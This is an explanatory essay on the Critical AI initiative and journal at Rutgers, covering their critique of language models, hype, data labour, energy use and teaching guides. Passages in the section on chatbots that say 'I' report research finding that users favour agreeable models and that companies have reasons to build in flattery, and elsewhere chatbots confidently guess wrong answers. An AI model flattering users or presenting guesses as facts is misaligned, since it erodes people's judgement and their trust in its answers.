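# Critical AI at Rutgers: the initiative, its journal and its critique of artificial intelligence

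## The Rutgers initiative and its journal

Critical AI is both an interdisciplinary initiative at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the journal that grew out of it. Lauren M. E. Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature who specialises in the Victorian period, chairs the initiative and edits the journal, which Duke University Press has published since October 2023. Her colleagues come from computer science, philosophy, law, history and several other fields. They use the methods of the humanities to study artificial intelligence, the companies that sell it and the claims that people make for it.

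The word "critical" is easily misunderstood. In an autumn 2023 interview, *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort* (Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences), Goodlad explained that it "does not necessarily mean negative or even skeptical". She meant research with enough judgement and discernment to ask relevant questions and pursue them rigorously. If a company presents its product as progress, a critical scholar asks what kind of progress, for whom, and with what effects. The word also has a more political sense. On Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page, the editors declare the journal open to ideas from "antiracist, decolonial, and democratic political practices". Scholars of writing are still discussing what the word means. In *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, Sano-Franchini (2026) proposes studying chatbot interfaces closely as one way to slow down amid a seeming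 march towards automation.

The term "AI" also needs explaining, since it covers image recognition, game-playing programs, hiring software and much else. Goodlad said in the same interview that what is called AI is usually prediction from data. Most of the public has encountered it in the form of the large language model (LLM), a statistical model of text. Developers split a very large collection of writing into short units (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until it gives a high probability to the unit that actually comes next. To produce text, the program picks a likely next unit, adds it to the passage and repeats. Generative AI is the wider category of systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request.

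Goodlad (2023) called the mechanism "probabilistic mimicry" in *Critical AI Literacy*, a set of slides for a librarians' webinar. The phrase suits the first stage of training but fits the later stages less well, because developers then reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, and the result no longer simply copies the statistics of the source texts.

### A name shared with a field

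Critical AI studies, the wider scholarly field, has no headquarters and no single journal. It is easy to confuse with Goodlad's journal because in June 2023, four months before that journal's first issue, another Duke journal, *American Literature*, published a special issue titled "Critical AI: A Field in Formation", edited by the literary scholars Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee. In their introduction, Raley and Rhee (2023) accept that the term AI is reductive, even absurd, but keep it as shorthand for "an assemblage of technological arrangements and sociotechnical practices".

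Raley and Rhee open with the artist Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months in the Netherlands, labelled the prints by hand ("dead", "some stripes") and used the pictures to train an image generator. Visitors to the gallery could see the collecting and sorting that anonymous online workers do for most commercial data sets. Raley and Rhee want critics to engage this closely with the technology. They ask for technical literacy (how to read the code), sociocultural literacy (how AI serves new forms of capital) and historical literacy (where neural networks and probability came from).

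Raley and Rhee mapped a field, mainly for literary scholars, in one issue of an established journal. The Rutgers group is a standing institution with a committee, grants, events and a programme for teachers. Raley also sits on the advisory board of Goodlad's journal, and other scholars group the two projects together. McKelvey (2024), for example, cites both as critical AI studies in the introduction to a journal issue on publics and publicity.

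*The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024) surveys American projects and their funders, using Raley and Rhee's definition, and shows how wide the field has become. Leonard includes independent bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, as well as five university centres that shared $2.72 million of federal humanities money in 2024. He excludes the National Science Foundation's AI institutes because, he says, they investigate how society should use AI and never whether it should. That distinction may be too strict for Rutgers, where Goodlad has since held a National Science Foundation planning grant.

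### From a letter to a working group

Much of the initiative's early direction came from an argument about hype. In January 2020 the Modern Language Association, the main American body for scholars of literature and languages, held a convention session on AI with four researchers from Microsoft. Wai Chee Dimock, then editor of the association's journal *PMLA*, discussed the session in a column that May. She repeated the warning that AI might make educated people superfluous, and cited a start-up's promise that machines would write better screenplays than humans within five years.

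Goodlad answered in a letter to the editor. She granted that AI research would probably keep making impressive strides, but she objected that scholars were taking their picture of it from industry. She argued that terms such as "neural network" suggest that engineers have copied the brain, when the systems in fact extract patterns from huge stores of data, an approach that favours the richest companies. Such systems excel at particular tasks without understanding them, so a program can defeat the best Go player and have no sense of winning. In her view, GPT-3 was likewise fluent without understanding. OpenAI had introduced this language model in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters (its predecessor had 1.5 billion, as Raley and Rhee record). Talk of replacing educated people therefore misdescribed the technology, she argued. It also served those who sell it, because it led citizens to treat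 as inevitable what they could decide for themselves, such as whether to spend public money on roads for driverless cars or to let software judge job applicants by their faces.

Goodlad wrote the letter before ChatGPT was released. She allowed that future programs might answer factual questions consistently or assemble something like a Wikipedia article from existing ones, but models have since gone far beyond that. Her point about who should decide does not depend on her technical forecast.

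By then Goodlad was already assembling a working group at Rutgers. The Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences dates the group to 2018, but the grant application that became NEH's *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence* gives that as the year she visited the Australian National University (ANU) and first explored common interests with Katherine Bode, who studies literary archives as data. According to the same application, Goodlad was still putting the group together around January 2020, so the earlier date probably marks the first conversations. The group began as a working group of the university's humanities centre and has since become "an established interdisciplinary initiative", in the words of the Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis. Its first public series ran in February and March 2021 and opened with a lecture on AI and social control by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who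 had helped to organise the company's workers.

The application won a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, and the reasoning in the application shaped much of what followed. Critics often call AI a black box, meaning that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its results. Goodlad and Bode thought the metaphor was useful up to a point but too convenient for the companies, because it implies that making software explainable would solve the whole problem. They wanted to "unbox" AI more fully by asking how people collect, curate and label the data, and who is harmed. They also objected to engineers' usual practice of inviting a token philosopher or literary critic to supply guardrails after others have settled the goal.

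Two series of free, public online workshops came out of this. "Ethics of Data Curation" ran for six meetings between 7 October and 16 December 2021. Bode and the Rutgers computer scientist Matthew Stone led the first meeting, on the 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without reference to meaning. "Data Ontologies" followed, with seven meetings and a book talk. Computer scientists use "ontology" to mean an encoded representation of knowledge, while philosophers use it to mean the study of what exists. The organisers wanted both senses because the way people model the world in data affects what they find there. Session topics included artificial general intelligence, Indigenous data, hidden labour and the scraping of websites.

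The second series began in February 2022, although the initiative's own events page, Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Archived Events* (2021), lists it under the heading "February – May 2021". The introduction to that page dates the start of the series to February 2022, after the autumn workshops, and the registration details on the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's *Critical AI* page list the first meeting as Thursday 10 February 2022. In 2021, 10 February was a Wednesday. The error in the heading is an easy one to make because the separate inaugural series did take place in early 2021.

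According to Critical AI @ Rutgers' *About Us*, three Rutgers bodies now support the initiative: the Center for Cultural Analysis, the Center for Cognitive Science and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Collaboratory. The steering committee that runs it consists of Goodlad, 18 other members and four ex officio members, according to Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Steering Committee*. Three of the 18 are professors of computer science or engineering and three are philosophers; the others include a cell biologist, a medical anthropologist, an urban planner and an art curator. The initiative has received outside funding from the NEH, the National Science Foundation and the Mellon Foundation, though the federal government cancelled an NEH grant in April 2025, according to UCHRI's *Lauren Goodlad* profile.

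### The journal and its rules

*Critical AI* appears twice a year. Its editors aim to widen circles of scholarship across disciplines and borders, encourage informed citizens, and foster a democratic culture in which the public helps develop and evaluate digital technologies. They accept think pieces of 2,500 to 3,000 words and essays of up to 8,000 words, and they ask for prose that readers in any discipline can follow, with few specialist terms and few section headings.

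The journal's editors regard "artificial intelligence" as a label for many different technologies and, at present, as a marketing term. Under the rules that Duke University Press sets out for authors, contributors should therefore discuss a particular technology in its particular applications, and may put "AI" in quotation marks when they mean the popular notion. The journal's contents reflect this approach. *Unmaking AI* (Munn, Magee and colleagues, 2025), for instance, examines one image generator and does not try to judge "AI" at large.

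Leonard recommends the same habit to the whole field, for a reason that bears on its survival. Critical scholars stake their credibility on the thesis that AI models are less revolutionary than the promoters claim, and yet they rely on public excitement about AI for interest and funding. Work on "AI" in general may date with the boom. Work on a named type of model should last longer, Leonard thinks, and he suggests that authors start by writing "transformer-based language models are" where they would have written "AI is". (The transformer is the design behind most current LLMs.)

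The journal also refuses work that generative AI has substantially written. Authors may still use the tools, but they must disclose any use in a general statement and cite each specific use, in text, images or tables, as they would an outside source.

The journal has 29 associate editors under Goodlad and her managing editor, and an international advisory board of another 29. Many are literary scholars, historians or anthropologists, but many others build or audit computer systems. They include Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper with others. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane study failures and biases in AI systems and their data, and Safiya Noble wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism and sexism in commercial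 search engines. Whittaker is also an associate editor.

The journal therefore has technical expertise to draw on, but its selection of board members leans one way. Most of the technologists on the board made their names by exposing what AI systems get wrong, and none of the 58 people is listed with an affiliation to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft. Authors can expect experts to correct their technical mistakes, but to challenge them less on a suspicion of the industry that they share. The people involved are also a fairly close-knit group. Six of the nine guest speakers in the inaugural series of 2021 now sit on one of the two boards, as do three of the five people whom Goodlad, in her *PMLA* letter, proposed for future convention sessions.

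### Issues and series

The first issue, "Data Worlds", edited by Bode and Goodlad, drew on the workshops. The Rutgers English Department lists several workshop participants among the contributors: the literary critic Christopher Newfield with a call for epistemic equality, the artist Sam Lavigne with a manifesto on scraping, and the design theorist Sasha Costanza-Chock in an interview. The clearest link between a workshop and an article began in February 2022, when the anthropologist Caroline Schuster co-led a session on "Seeing Like a Market", an influential essay by the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy about how firms extract value from data. Schuster and Schuster (2023) respond to that essay in *Thick Description for Critical AI*. They argue that the metaphor of sight helps to make the union of power, knowledge and profit look inevitable, and that detailed description of how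 people work with data, with attention to bodies and to senses other than vision, can bring out possibilities that the metaphor hides.

Goodlad and Stone then edited a double issue on chatbots, dated April and October 2024 in Goodlad's profile at the Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice. Their introduction, "Beyond Chatbot-K", makes the journal's fullest case against the claims made for language models. The table combines these listings with the journal's announcements of new articles, posted on the social network Mastodon.

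| Issue | Date | Theme or main contents | Contributors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–2 | October 2023 | "Data Worlds", edited by Bode and Goodlad | Newfield, Lavigne, Costanza-Chock, Schuster and Schuster; reviews by Heather Love, Seth Perlow and France Winddance Twine |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | April and October 2024 | Large language models, generative AI and the rise of chatbots, edited by Goodlad and Stone | Bender and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (interview), Kathryn Conrad |
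| Volume 3 | 2025 | Error in language models, human judgement, the hidden costs of "frictionless" image-making, artists' misuse of AI tools | Johan Fredrikzon, Luke Fernandez, Jakko Kemper, the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, Munn and colleagues |

Volume 4 opened in 2026 with issue 4.1, which Critical AI @ Rutgers was announcing as the latest that summer.

Four series run across the issues. Marit MacArthur edits the one on generative AI and writing in higher education, John Modern the one on generative AI "and/as" religion, and Michael Szalay "AI's Cultures of Value". Alexa Alice Joubin edits the fourth, on embodiment. In her call for papers, *Virtuality, Embodiment, and Meaning-Making in AI Technologies*, she asks how talking to a chatbot differs from engaging with a character in a novel or a play. She also asks whether meaning could come from text alone, without any contact with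 the physical world, and how critics might strengthen or reappraise the familiar objection that AI has no body. A good deal of what the journal has published about language models relies on that objection.

### "Unmaking AI"

The article by Luke Munn, Liam Magee, Vanicka Arora and Awais Hameed Khan in issue 3.2 is fairly typical of the journal's contributions. It is about text-to-image models, which turn written prompts into pictures. They write that these models are powerful and problematic, and that the public understands little about them. They offer a three-part procedure for investigating such a model, and call each part a lens.

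The investigator first "unmakes" the ecosystem by analysing the values, structures and incentives around the model's production. The investigator then examines the images and text on which the model draws, including their particularities and biases. Finally, the investigator studies the output by writing prompts, reflecting on the resulting pictures, altering the prompts and trying again, to bring out the model's logic. Munn and colleagues apply these three lenses to Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022.

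The journal's announcement contrasts this with "surface-level bias metrics". For example, a researcher could request a thousand pictures of a doctor and count how many show a woman. She might find a skew, but the count would not reveal whether it came from the photographs, the captions strangers had attached to them, or a company's decision about what to filter out. The first two lenses address those possible causes.

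The choice of Stable Diffusion makes the method look easier than it often will be. Its developers released the model for anyone to download and trained it on a public index of captioned web images, so outsiders could inspect a good part of the data. Many commercial rivals keep their training data secret. Investigators of those models would have to infer the data from the company's statements and the model's pictures, so they would have little to examine through the middle lens. The third lens makes comparison harder, because two people who prompt and reflect may come away with different readings. A count is shallower, but it lets a researcher compare one model with another or this year's version with last year's.

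## The critique of large language models and AI hype

Goodlad and Stone made their case in "Beyond Chatbot-K" (2024). Goodlad has since added a theory of language to it, and the initiative keeps an updated summary for teachers, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2025). The case consists of six claims of different kinds, which are easy to treat as one because the same people usually make them all. Some depend on what a word such as "meaning" covers, some on facts that a researcher can check, and some on who ought to make decisions about technology.

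| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" is a marketing label for several technologies | Conceptual, with an empirical part | One system that does many of the jobs grouped under the name |
| Language models capture the forms of language and not its meaning | Conceptual | A better account of what meaning requires |
| Chatbots that say "I" exploit the ELIZA effect | Empirical about users, political about companies | Users who keep their distance whatever the design |
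| Hidden data workers make the systems look cleverer than they are | Empirical | Good results on tasks that no worker prepared |
| Scraped data, bias, energy use and concentrated power are built into the business | Empirical and political | Companies that succeed without them |
| Version numbers create a false air of inevitable progress | Political, with an empirical part | Large measured gains, though only against "false" |

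### A label for several technologies

Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the term in a funding application for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. He and his co-authors needed a name that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to the funder and distinguish their work from what Norbert Wiener and others called cybernetics. Bender thinks that sellers still profit from grouping different technologies under one name, because an impressive chatbot makes unrelated products seem more credible, including software that purports to recognise criminals from their faces. Fisher reports in *Introduction*, the opening piece of an essay series on AI, that Ricky Crano of the University of California, Irvine, calls the phrase a "fundamental misnomer".

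This point about the word is hard to dispute. Bender also makes a factual claim, that the technologies under the label "are all separate systems" built for their own purposes. That is true of software that predicts protein shapes or matches photographs of faces, but less true of anything that involves language, where one model now translates, writes code and calculates. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf agents, meaning language models with software that lets them search the web and run programs, on 50 unpublished research problems from eleven areas of theoretical physics. The best agent answered 98% correctly. The researchers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

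Goodlad directs her criticism at generative AI. She exempts other work labeled AI that finds patterns in carefully curated data, such as research on climate, radiology or new drugs.

### Signifiers without signs

Goodlad's argument about meaning starts from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who divided the linguistic sign into a signifier (the sound or written form) and a signified (the concept). He also distinguished *langue*, the system that speakers of a language share, from *parole*, what somebody says on a particular occasion. In an interview about her essay in the journal *Representations*, "We Have Always Been Action Theorists", Goodlad says that language models train on signifiers but not on signs (University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026)).

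A guest says to her host, "It's cold in here." The signifiers are the sounds, or the letters if the remark is written down. The signifieds include the idea of low temperature. *Langue* supplies the grammar and the contrast between "cold" and "cool". None of this is enough to show her point, which is that she wants him to shut the window and to realise that she wants this. He realises it because he can feel the draught and knows that she is too polite to ask.

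A language model receives the sentence as a string of numbered units, and its training has made words like "window" and "heating" more likely to follow. It may well reply, "Shall I close the window?", as a considerate host would. But in Goodlad's view this reply isn't an offer, because there is no one who feels the cold or wants the guest to be comfortable.

The theory behind this treats language as action. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad takes it partly from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who held that people use language when they want "addressees to recognize what they mean". She adds the philosopher Jacques Derrida's phrase *vouloir-dire*, French for "meaning" and literally "wanting to say". Her title refers to literary critics, who she argues already rely on such a theory when they teach writing as a process, even though many learned a simplified version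 of Derrida that left them wary of talking about anything except texts.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had reached a similar position from linguistics in their 2021 paper on stochastic parrots. Stone, Goodlad and the engineer Mark Sammons then traced the idea's history in the 2024 double issue. The transformer's developers wanted a "probabilistic scorer" for transcription and translation. A speech recogniser that could transcribe the same sounds as "two tickets" or "to tickets" must score which is more likely, and a chatbot uses such a scorer to produce new text word by word.

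Goodlad's own comparison suggests that "signifiers but not signs" is too strong. She says that language models resemble the "distributional hypothesis" of the linguist Zelig Harris more closely than they resemble *langue*. Harris proposed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. If he was right, a model of those contexts should capture a good deal about how concepts relate to one another. It would be safer to say that the model performs no act of meaning.

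Other humanities scholars doubt that meaning needs a speaker. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, agree that it is essential to treat a chatbot's side of a conversation as having no intention behind it. But they also cite Roland Barthes, who held that the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention, determines what a text means. eCampusOntario's *Do chatbots have language*, a page in a linguistics textbook, contrasts two housemates discussing dinner, who share a goal, with a cook who supplies the meaning of a recipe-like text produced by a machine. *Does Writing have a Future?* links the parrot argument to logocentrism, the habit in Western thought of treating words as secondary to the mind behind them. Derrida made that habit famous by attacking it, so both sides claim his support. Goodlad can reply that Derrida also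 wrote about intention. On Barthes's view, however, a reader who finds meaning in an authorless text is not making a mistake, and Goodlad's theory explains less about that reader than about the guest and the host.

### What high scores can settle

Chandra and colleagues' results bear only indirectly on this dispute. One of their problems is to calculate a quantity from black-hole theory in four dimensions. Solving it requires finding a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapting its equations and writing a program that still works where those equations break down. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, solved the problems at an average cost of under $3 each.

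A philosopher who thinks that understanding a word means being able to use it correctly in new situations will count this score as evidence of understanding. Goodlad thinks that understanding language is something embodied people do with one another, so even a perfect score would not count against her claim. The score supports a conclusion about meaning only if competent use is enough for understanding, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

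Because no performance can refute the critics' claim, it cannot predict performance either. Yet Critical AI @ Rutgers attributes chatbots' false statements to "the lack of a fundamental understanding of language and the world". If that lack caused errors in general, it should have caused more than one error in 50 hard problems. Memory explains part of the result. Astra still scored 92% without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have effectively memorised large parts of the literature. But experts had often altered the published problems so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

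The evidence that language models are unreliable is stronger when considered on its own. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, whose 2025 test the Rutgers summary cites, found that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort still guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Its October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for one version of Google's Gemini 4. This spread suggests that wrong guessing, though a serious fault in a product, depends heavily on how developers train and tune a model and does not follow simply from its being a language model.

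### Chatbots that say "I"

The ELIZA effect takes its name from a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. If a user typed "You hate me", one rule swapped the pronouns and another added a stock opening, which gave "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions, because such a conversation needs hardly any knowledge of the world. His secretary still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender explains that people understand any language by working out what the speaker must have been trying to convey. This requires them to imagine a mind, and they cannot easily stop when the text has none behind it.

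According to Stone, Goodlad and Sammons, researchers from the 1960s to about 2012 generally tried not to encourage this, and OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice when it released a chatbot that speaks in the first person. The word "exploit" implies that somebody gains, and Critical AI @ Rutgers points to Meta's plan to personalise advertisements with what people tell its chatbot. It also cites Stanford research by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people are drawn to models that agree with them, even though such validation may erode their judgement. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to build in flattery. The summary also cites lawsuits over young people's suicides, which are grave but cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

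The claim about exploitation depends on the claim about meaning, because crediting a program with understanding is a mistake only if it has none. People who credited ELIZA with understanding were plainly mistaken. Someone who trusts GPT-6 Astra with a calculation may not be mistaken, but someone who believes that it cares about her probably is. The critics' case is strongest on companionship and therapy, where they can make it without a theory of language, using only evidence about what happens to users.

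### Data workers

Goodlad says that companies rely on "armies of human data workers" to make models look smarter than they are. Bender cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that about 80% of the effort in a machine-learning product is data work, much of it insecure and badly paid. Workers label examples and rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. Sometimes people do work that customers think is automated, as when workers in India handled purchases in Amazon shops.

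In the Amazon case the machine's ability was partly a pretence, whereas a person who rated a chatbot's answers last year helped to shape it but is not solving an unpublished physics problem for it today. The evidence about labour and pay is strong, but the fact that people trained a chatbot is weak evidence that it only looks clever. The work is also changing. By late 2025 the start-up Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and physicists by the task to annotate data, was worth $10 billion. Its rise confirms how much developers depend on human judgement, but it also suggests that the work is not uniformly low-skilled.

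### Data, bias, energy and power

The Rutgers summary lists many present harms and expresses doubt that companies can ever remove them entirely. Good evidence supports its claims about bias. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models associate speakers of African American English with stereotypes that resemble the most negative ones researchers have ever recorded, which date from before the civil rights movement. Klein and colleagues go further and advise developers to stop looking for a "representative" data set, because every collection reflects somebody's perspective.

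Scraping looks more like a choice, since companies can buy licences, and some do. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit on behalf of about 500,000 writers, after a judge had found its training lawful but its downloading of pirated books an infringement. Concentrated power also comes more from the business than from the technology. Goodlad quotes the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller, who says that "between ten and twenty men" direct the spending on data centres. But more than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM together in the open, although matching the leading models without such spending is much harder.

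The summary repeats an estimate that a chatbot query uses on average ten times as much energy as a web search. That ratio compares a 2023 figure of roughly 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query with the 0.3 watt-hours for a search that Google published in 2009. Newer figures for chatbots are much lower. The research institute Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query in February 2025, and Google reported that August that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24. A short chatbot question therefore uses about as much energy as a search did in 2009, though searches may use less now too.

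Long jobs are not comparable to a search. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on whole physics research projects, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and 194 tool calls a run. Total electricity use also matters more than the use per query. The Rutgers summary cites a projection that by 2028 AI could use as much electricity each year as 22% of American households, and critics would make a stronger argument by relying on totals like this.

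### Version numbers and "Beyond Chatbot-K"

The K in the title takes the place of a version number. Goodlad explains in the University of California Press interview that she and Stone chose it because technology companies "mythologize version numbers to create an aura of inexorable progress". They expected GPT-5 soon after the issue appeared. It was released in August 2025, and Goodlad thought it one of OpenAI's least impressive launches. Their target is technodeterminism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, describes a similar effect in the publicity around ChatGPT, which presented a battle among the technology giants as a spectacle.

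Version numbers are indeed a poor guide to what a customer is buying. In *FrontierPhysics*, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $2.79 a run at one effort setting and $10.35 at the next.

But Goodlad also said in August 2026 that there is "hardly a sentence" in the 2024 issue that she would not stand behind, and she warned against overstating how quickly the technology develops. The gains since 2024 are large. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

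She also said that running a model often costs considerably more than employing the workers it supposedly replaces, and that models "rarely can replace" them on any budget. This is wrong for a well-defined calculation, since $3 is far less than a day of an expert's pay. Her case is better for whole jobs. OpenAI's agents failed on more than half of those tasks, and succeeded on only a quarter of the work on code that serves models to users. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days, in addition to a salary. Chandra and colleagues add that a physicist must also find the right questions, and that agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in physics. However, a model can displace workers it cannot fully replace, because employers do not always wait for equal quality. Bender cites reports that translators lost work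 after ChatGPT appeared and received offers to correct machine output for less money.

The finances give Goodlad some support. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Investors may well have paid too much. That is weak evidence about what the models can do, because a company can lose money on a product that works, and OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year.

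AI progress can be fast without being inevitable. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. His call would be pointless if no one could change the pace. Goodlad's political claim requires only that progress is not inevitable, and she weakens it by tying it to doubts about the technology.

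### Offert and Dhaliwal's objection

Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), who work within critical AI studies, think the field has a problem of method. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, they call the project "more vital than ever" and include themselves in the criticism. They describe three "casuistries", or ways of stretching a theory or an example over cases it does not fit.

A critic commits the benchmark casuistry by treating one bad output as proof about a whole system. Image generators used to draw hands with extra fingers, even when the prompt asked for five, and many critics emphasized this fault. Developers then fixed it, and the criticism no longer applied. Because these systems produce different outputs from the same prompt, Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to think in probabilities, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he predicted how often a computer would deceive an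 average questioner after five minutes.

In the black box casuistry, a critic takes the metaphor literally and studies only a model's prompts and answers. IBM's website, for example, states that not even the engineers can explain what happens inside. Offert and Dhaliwal reply that developers build new models from known parts and older models, so critics can investigate that history. They connect the habit with "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel, who is now an associate editor of *Critical AI*. It means criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its own power.

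In the "stack casuistry", a critic takes a fault on the screen as evidence of a particular fault in the underlying structure. The paper's example is *Algorithms of Oppression* by Safiya Noble, who also edits for the journal. The paper accepts her conclusion that the problems are structural but questions her generalization from search results to "algorithms", since companies constantly test variants on users and the next search may run on a different system.

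The charge about black boxes applies least to *Critical AI*, since Goodlad and Bode were already trying to open them in their grant application. The other two charges apply in places. The Rutgers summary mentions that in May 2024 Google's AI Overview called Barack Obama the first Muslim president of the United States, and gives the probable cause as conspiracy theories in data scraped from dubious websites. The Associated Press reported at the time that the overview had cited a chapter by historians in an academic book, which mentioned the false theory without endorsing it. The critics had inferred the wrong fault from a real error. They assumed the model was repeating its training data, but it had looked up a respectable source and misread it.

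## Teaching critical AI literacies and design justice

The guide that contains the Obama example is mainly a handbook for teachers. Goodlad drafted it in 2023 with Sharon Stoerger, an assistant dean in the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, and an advisory council whose members included a librarian, a teacher of pharmacy and Matthew Stone. Critical AI @ Rutgers now calls it a "living document" with many co-authors. The group expanded it for autumn 2025 and in summer 2026 was working on another update for the new semester. There is also a shorter guide for students, which teachers can use to start a discussion.

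The advice became stricter between versions. In the 2023 text, Critical AI @ Rutgers allowed for teachers who encourage AI tools to give students experience with them, and offered a model rule that let students outline an assignment with a chatbot. The group had dropped both passages by autumn 2025. Goodlad's own view was firm from the start. In her slides of July 2023, she expected students to find good reasons to use some chatbots for some tasks, but did not count college writing among them.

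### What the group means by literacies

Critical AI literacies are the knowledge and judgement that let people decide whether and how to use AI, as citizens and not only as customers. Critical AI @ Rutgers lists five:

- telling the AI of science fiction from technologies that exist
- understanding what generative AI is, including how developers collect the data, why the output is probabilistic, what human labour it needs and what harm it does
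- separating hype from useful information
- distinguishing chatbots from conventional search engines, and knowing the problems of using chatbots for research
- recognising the dangers of the ELIZA effect, above all in chatbots that companies sell as companions, tutors or therapists

The item on search engines is the most outdated, because chatbots now routinely search the web before they answer. The group acknowledges this technique in a note but warns that the page a chatbot links to may not be the source of what it wrote. That warning is still useful, and it is easier to teach than a sharp distinction between search engines and chatbots.

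Some educators prefer "fluencies" to "literacies", because people in power have used literacy to exclude others. The Rutgers group replies that illiteracy was what disqualified people in those cases, so the remedy is to spread the knowledge widely. That answer is incomplete, because officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting and failed many who could read perfectly well. The harm came from the people who set and marked the tests, and a university that certifies AI literacy should keep that in mind.

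Most courses on AI for students teach them to write good prompts. The group doubts that prompting can be taught separately. People who ask a chatbot for a draft and then revise it need to know the subject, recognise a weak argument and control their own prose, and they acquire those abilities by writing. Tips on prompting are already widely available online. The guide cites a CNBC report from May 2024 that employers were receiving hundreds of identical cover letters from young applicants.

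The group's objection to "responsible use" is more political. It argues that the phrase usually means, in practice, that students must disclose or cite what a chatbot wrote. A citation does nothing for the writers whose work trained the model without their consent, and it cannot identify the real source of an idea. In the group's view, teachers who promote chatbots while listing their harms reduce ethics to acknowledging those harms and hoping the products will improve.

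The practical advice is more permissive than the theory behind it. If no teacher or student can neutralise the harms, as the group maintains, then a student who decides how to use a chatbot has already chosen wrongly, and the only decision left is whether to use one. None of the five literacies concerns using a chatbot well, either, so a student could master all of them and still not know when a model's help with a spreadsheet is worth having.

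### Policies, assignments and detectors

The guide contains sample wording for three kinds of course. A teacher who forbids AI tools can still allow search engines, spell-checking and simple grammar-checking, and ask students to certify that each assignment is their own work. A teacher who allows AI in part can keep the certification and add an exception, such as a week in which the class investigates a model's biases. In courses that allow AI, students are responsible for any errors and attach an appendix with their prompts, the output and a reflection on the result. If an assignment requires a tool, the group recommends offering an alternative to students who worry about their data.

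The right chatbot policy depends on what a course is meant to teach. A computer science teacher may ban chatbots from an introductory course, because beginners need to learn to program, but permit them in an advanced one. Environmental science students can study how much water and energy chatbots consume without using chatbots themselves.

The group suggests moving some work into the classroom and making the rest harder to hand over to AI. Students can write short responses by hand, sit an oral examination or take turns as note-taker for the class. For longer essays, the group advises teachers to let students choose a topic they care about, give substantial marks for preparatory work and reward specific evidence over polished grammar. In one exercise, students pick the passages of a reading they found difficult or interesting. The teacher then shows them an automated summary so that they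 can see what it left out.

Some of this advice relies on chatbot weaknesses that developers have been reducing. The group observes that chatbots tend to write in generalities and invent quotations, so an essay with exact quotations should be harder to fake. But a student can now upload the reading and ask the chatbot for passages from it. Having students write under supervision does not depend on these weaknesses.

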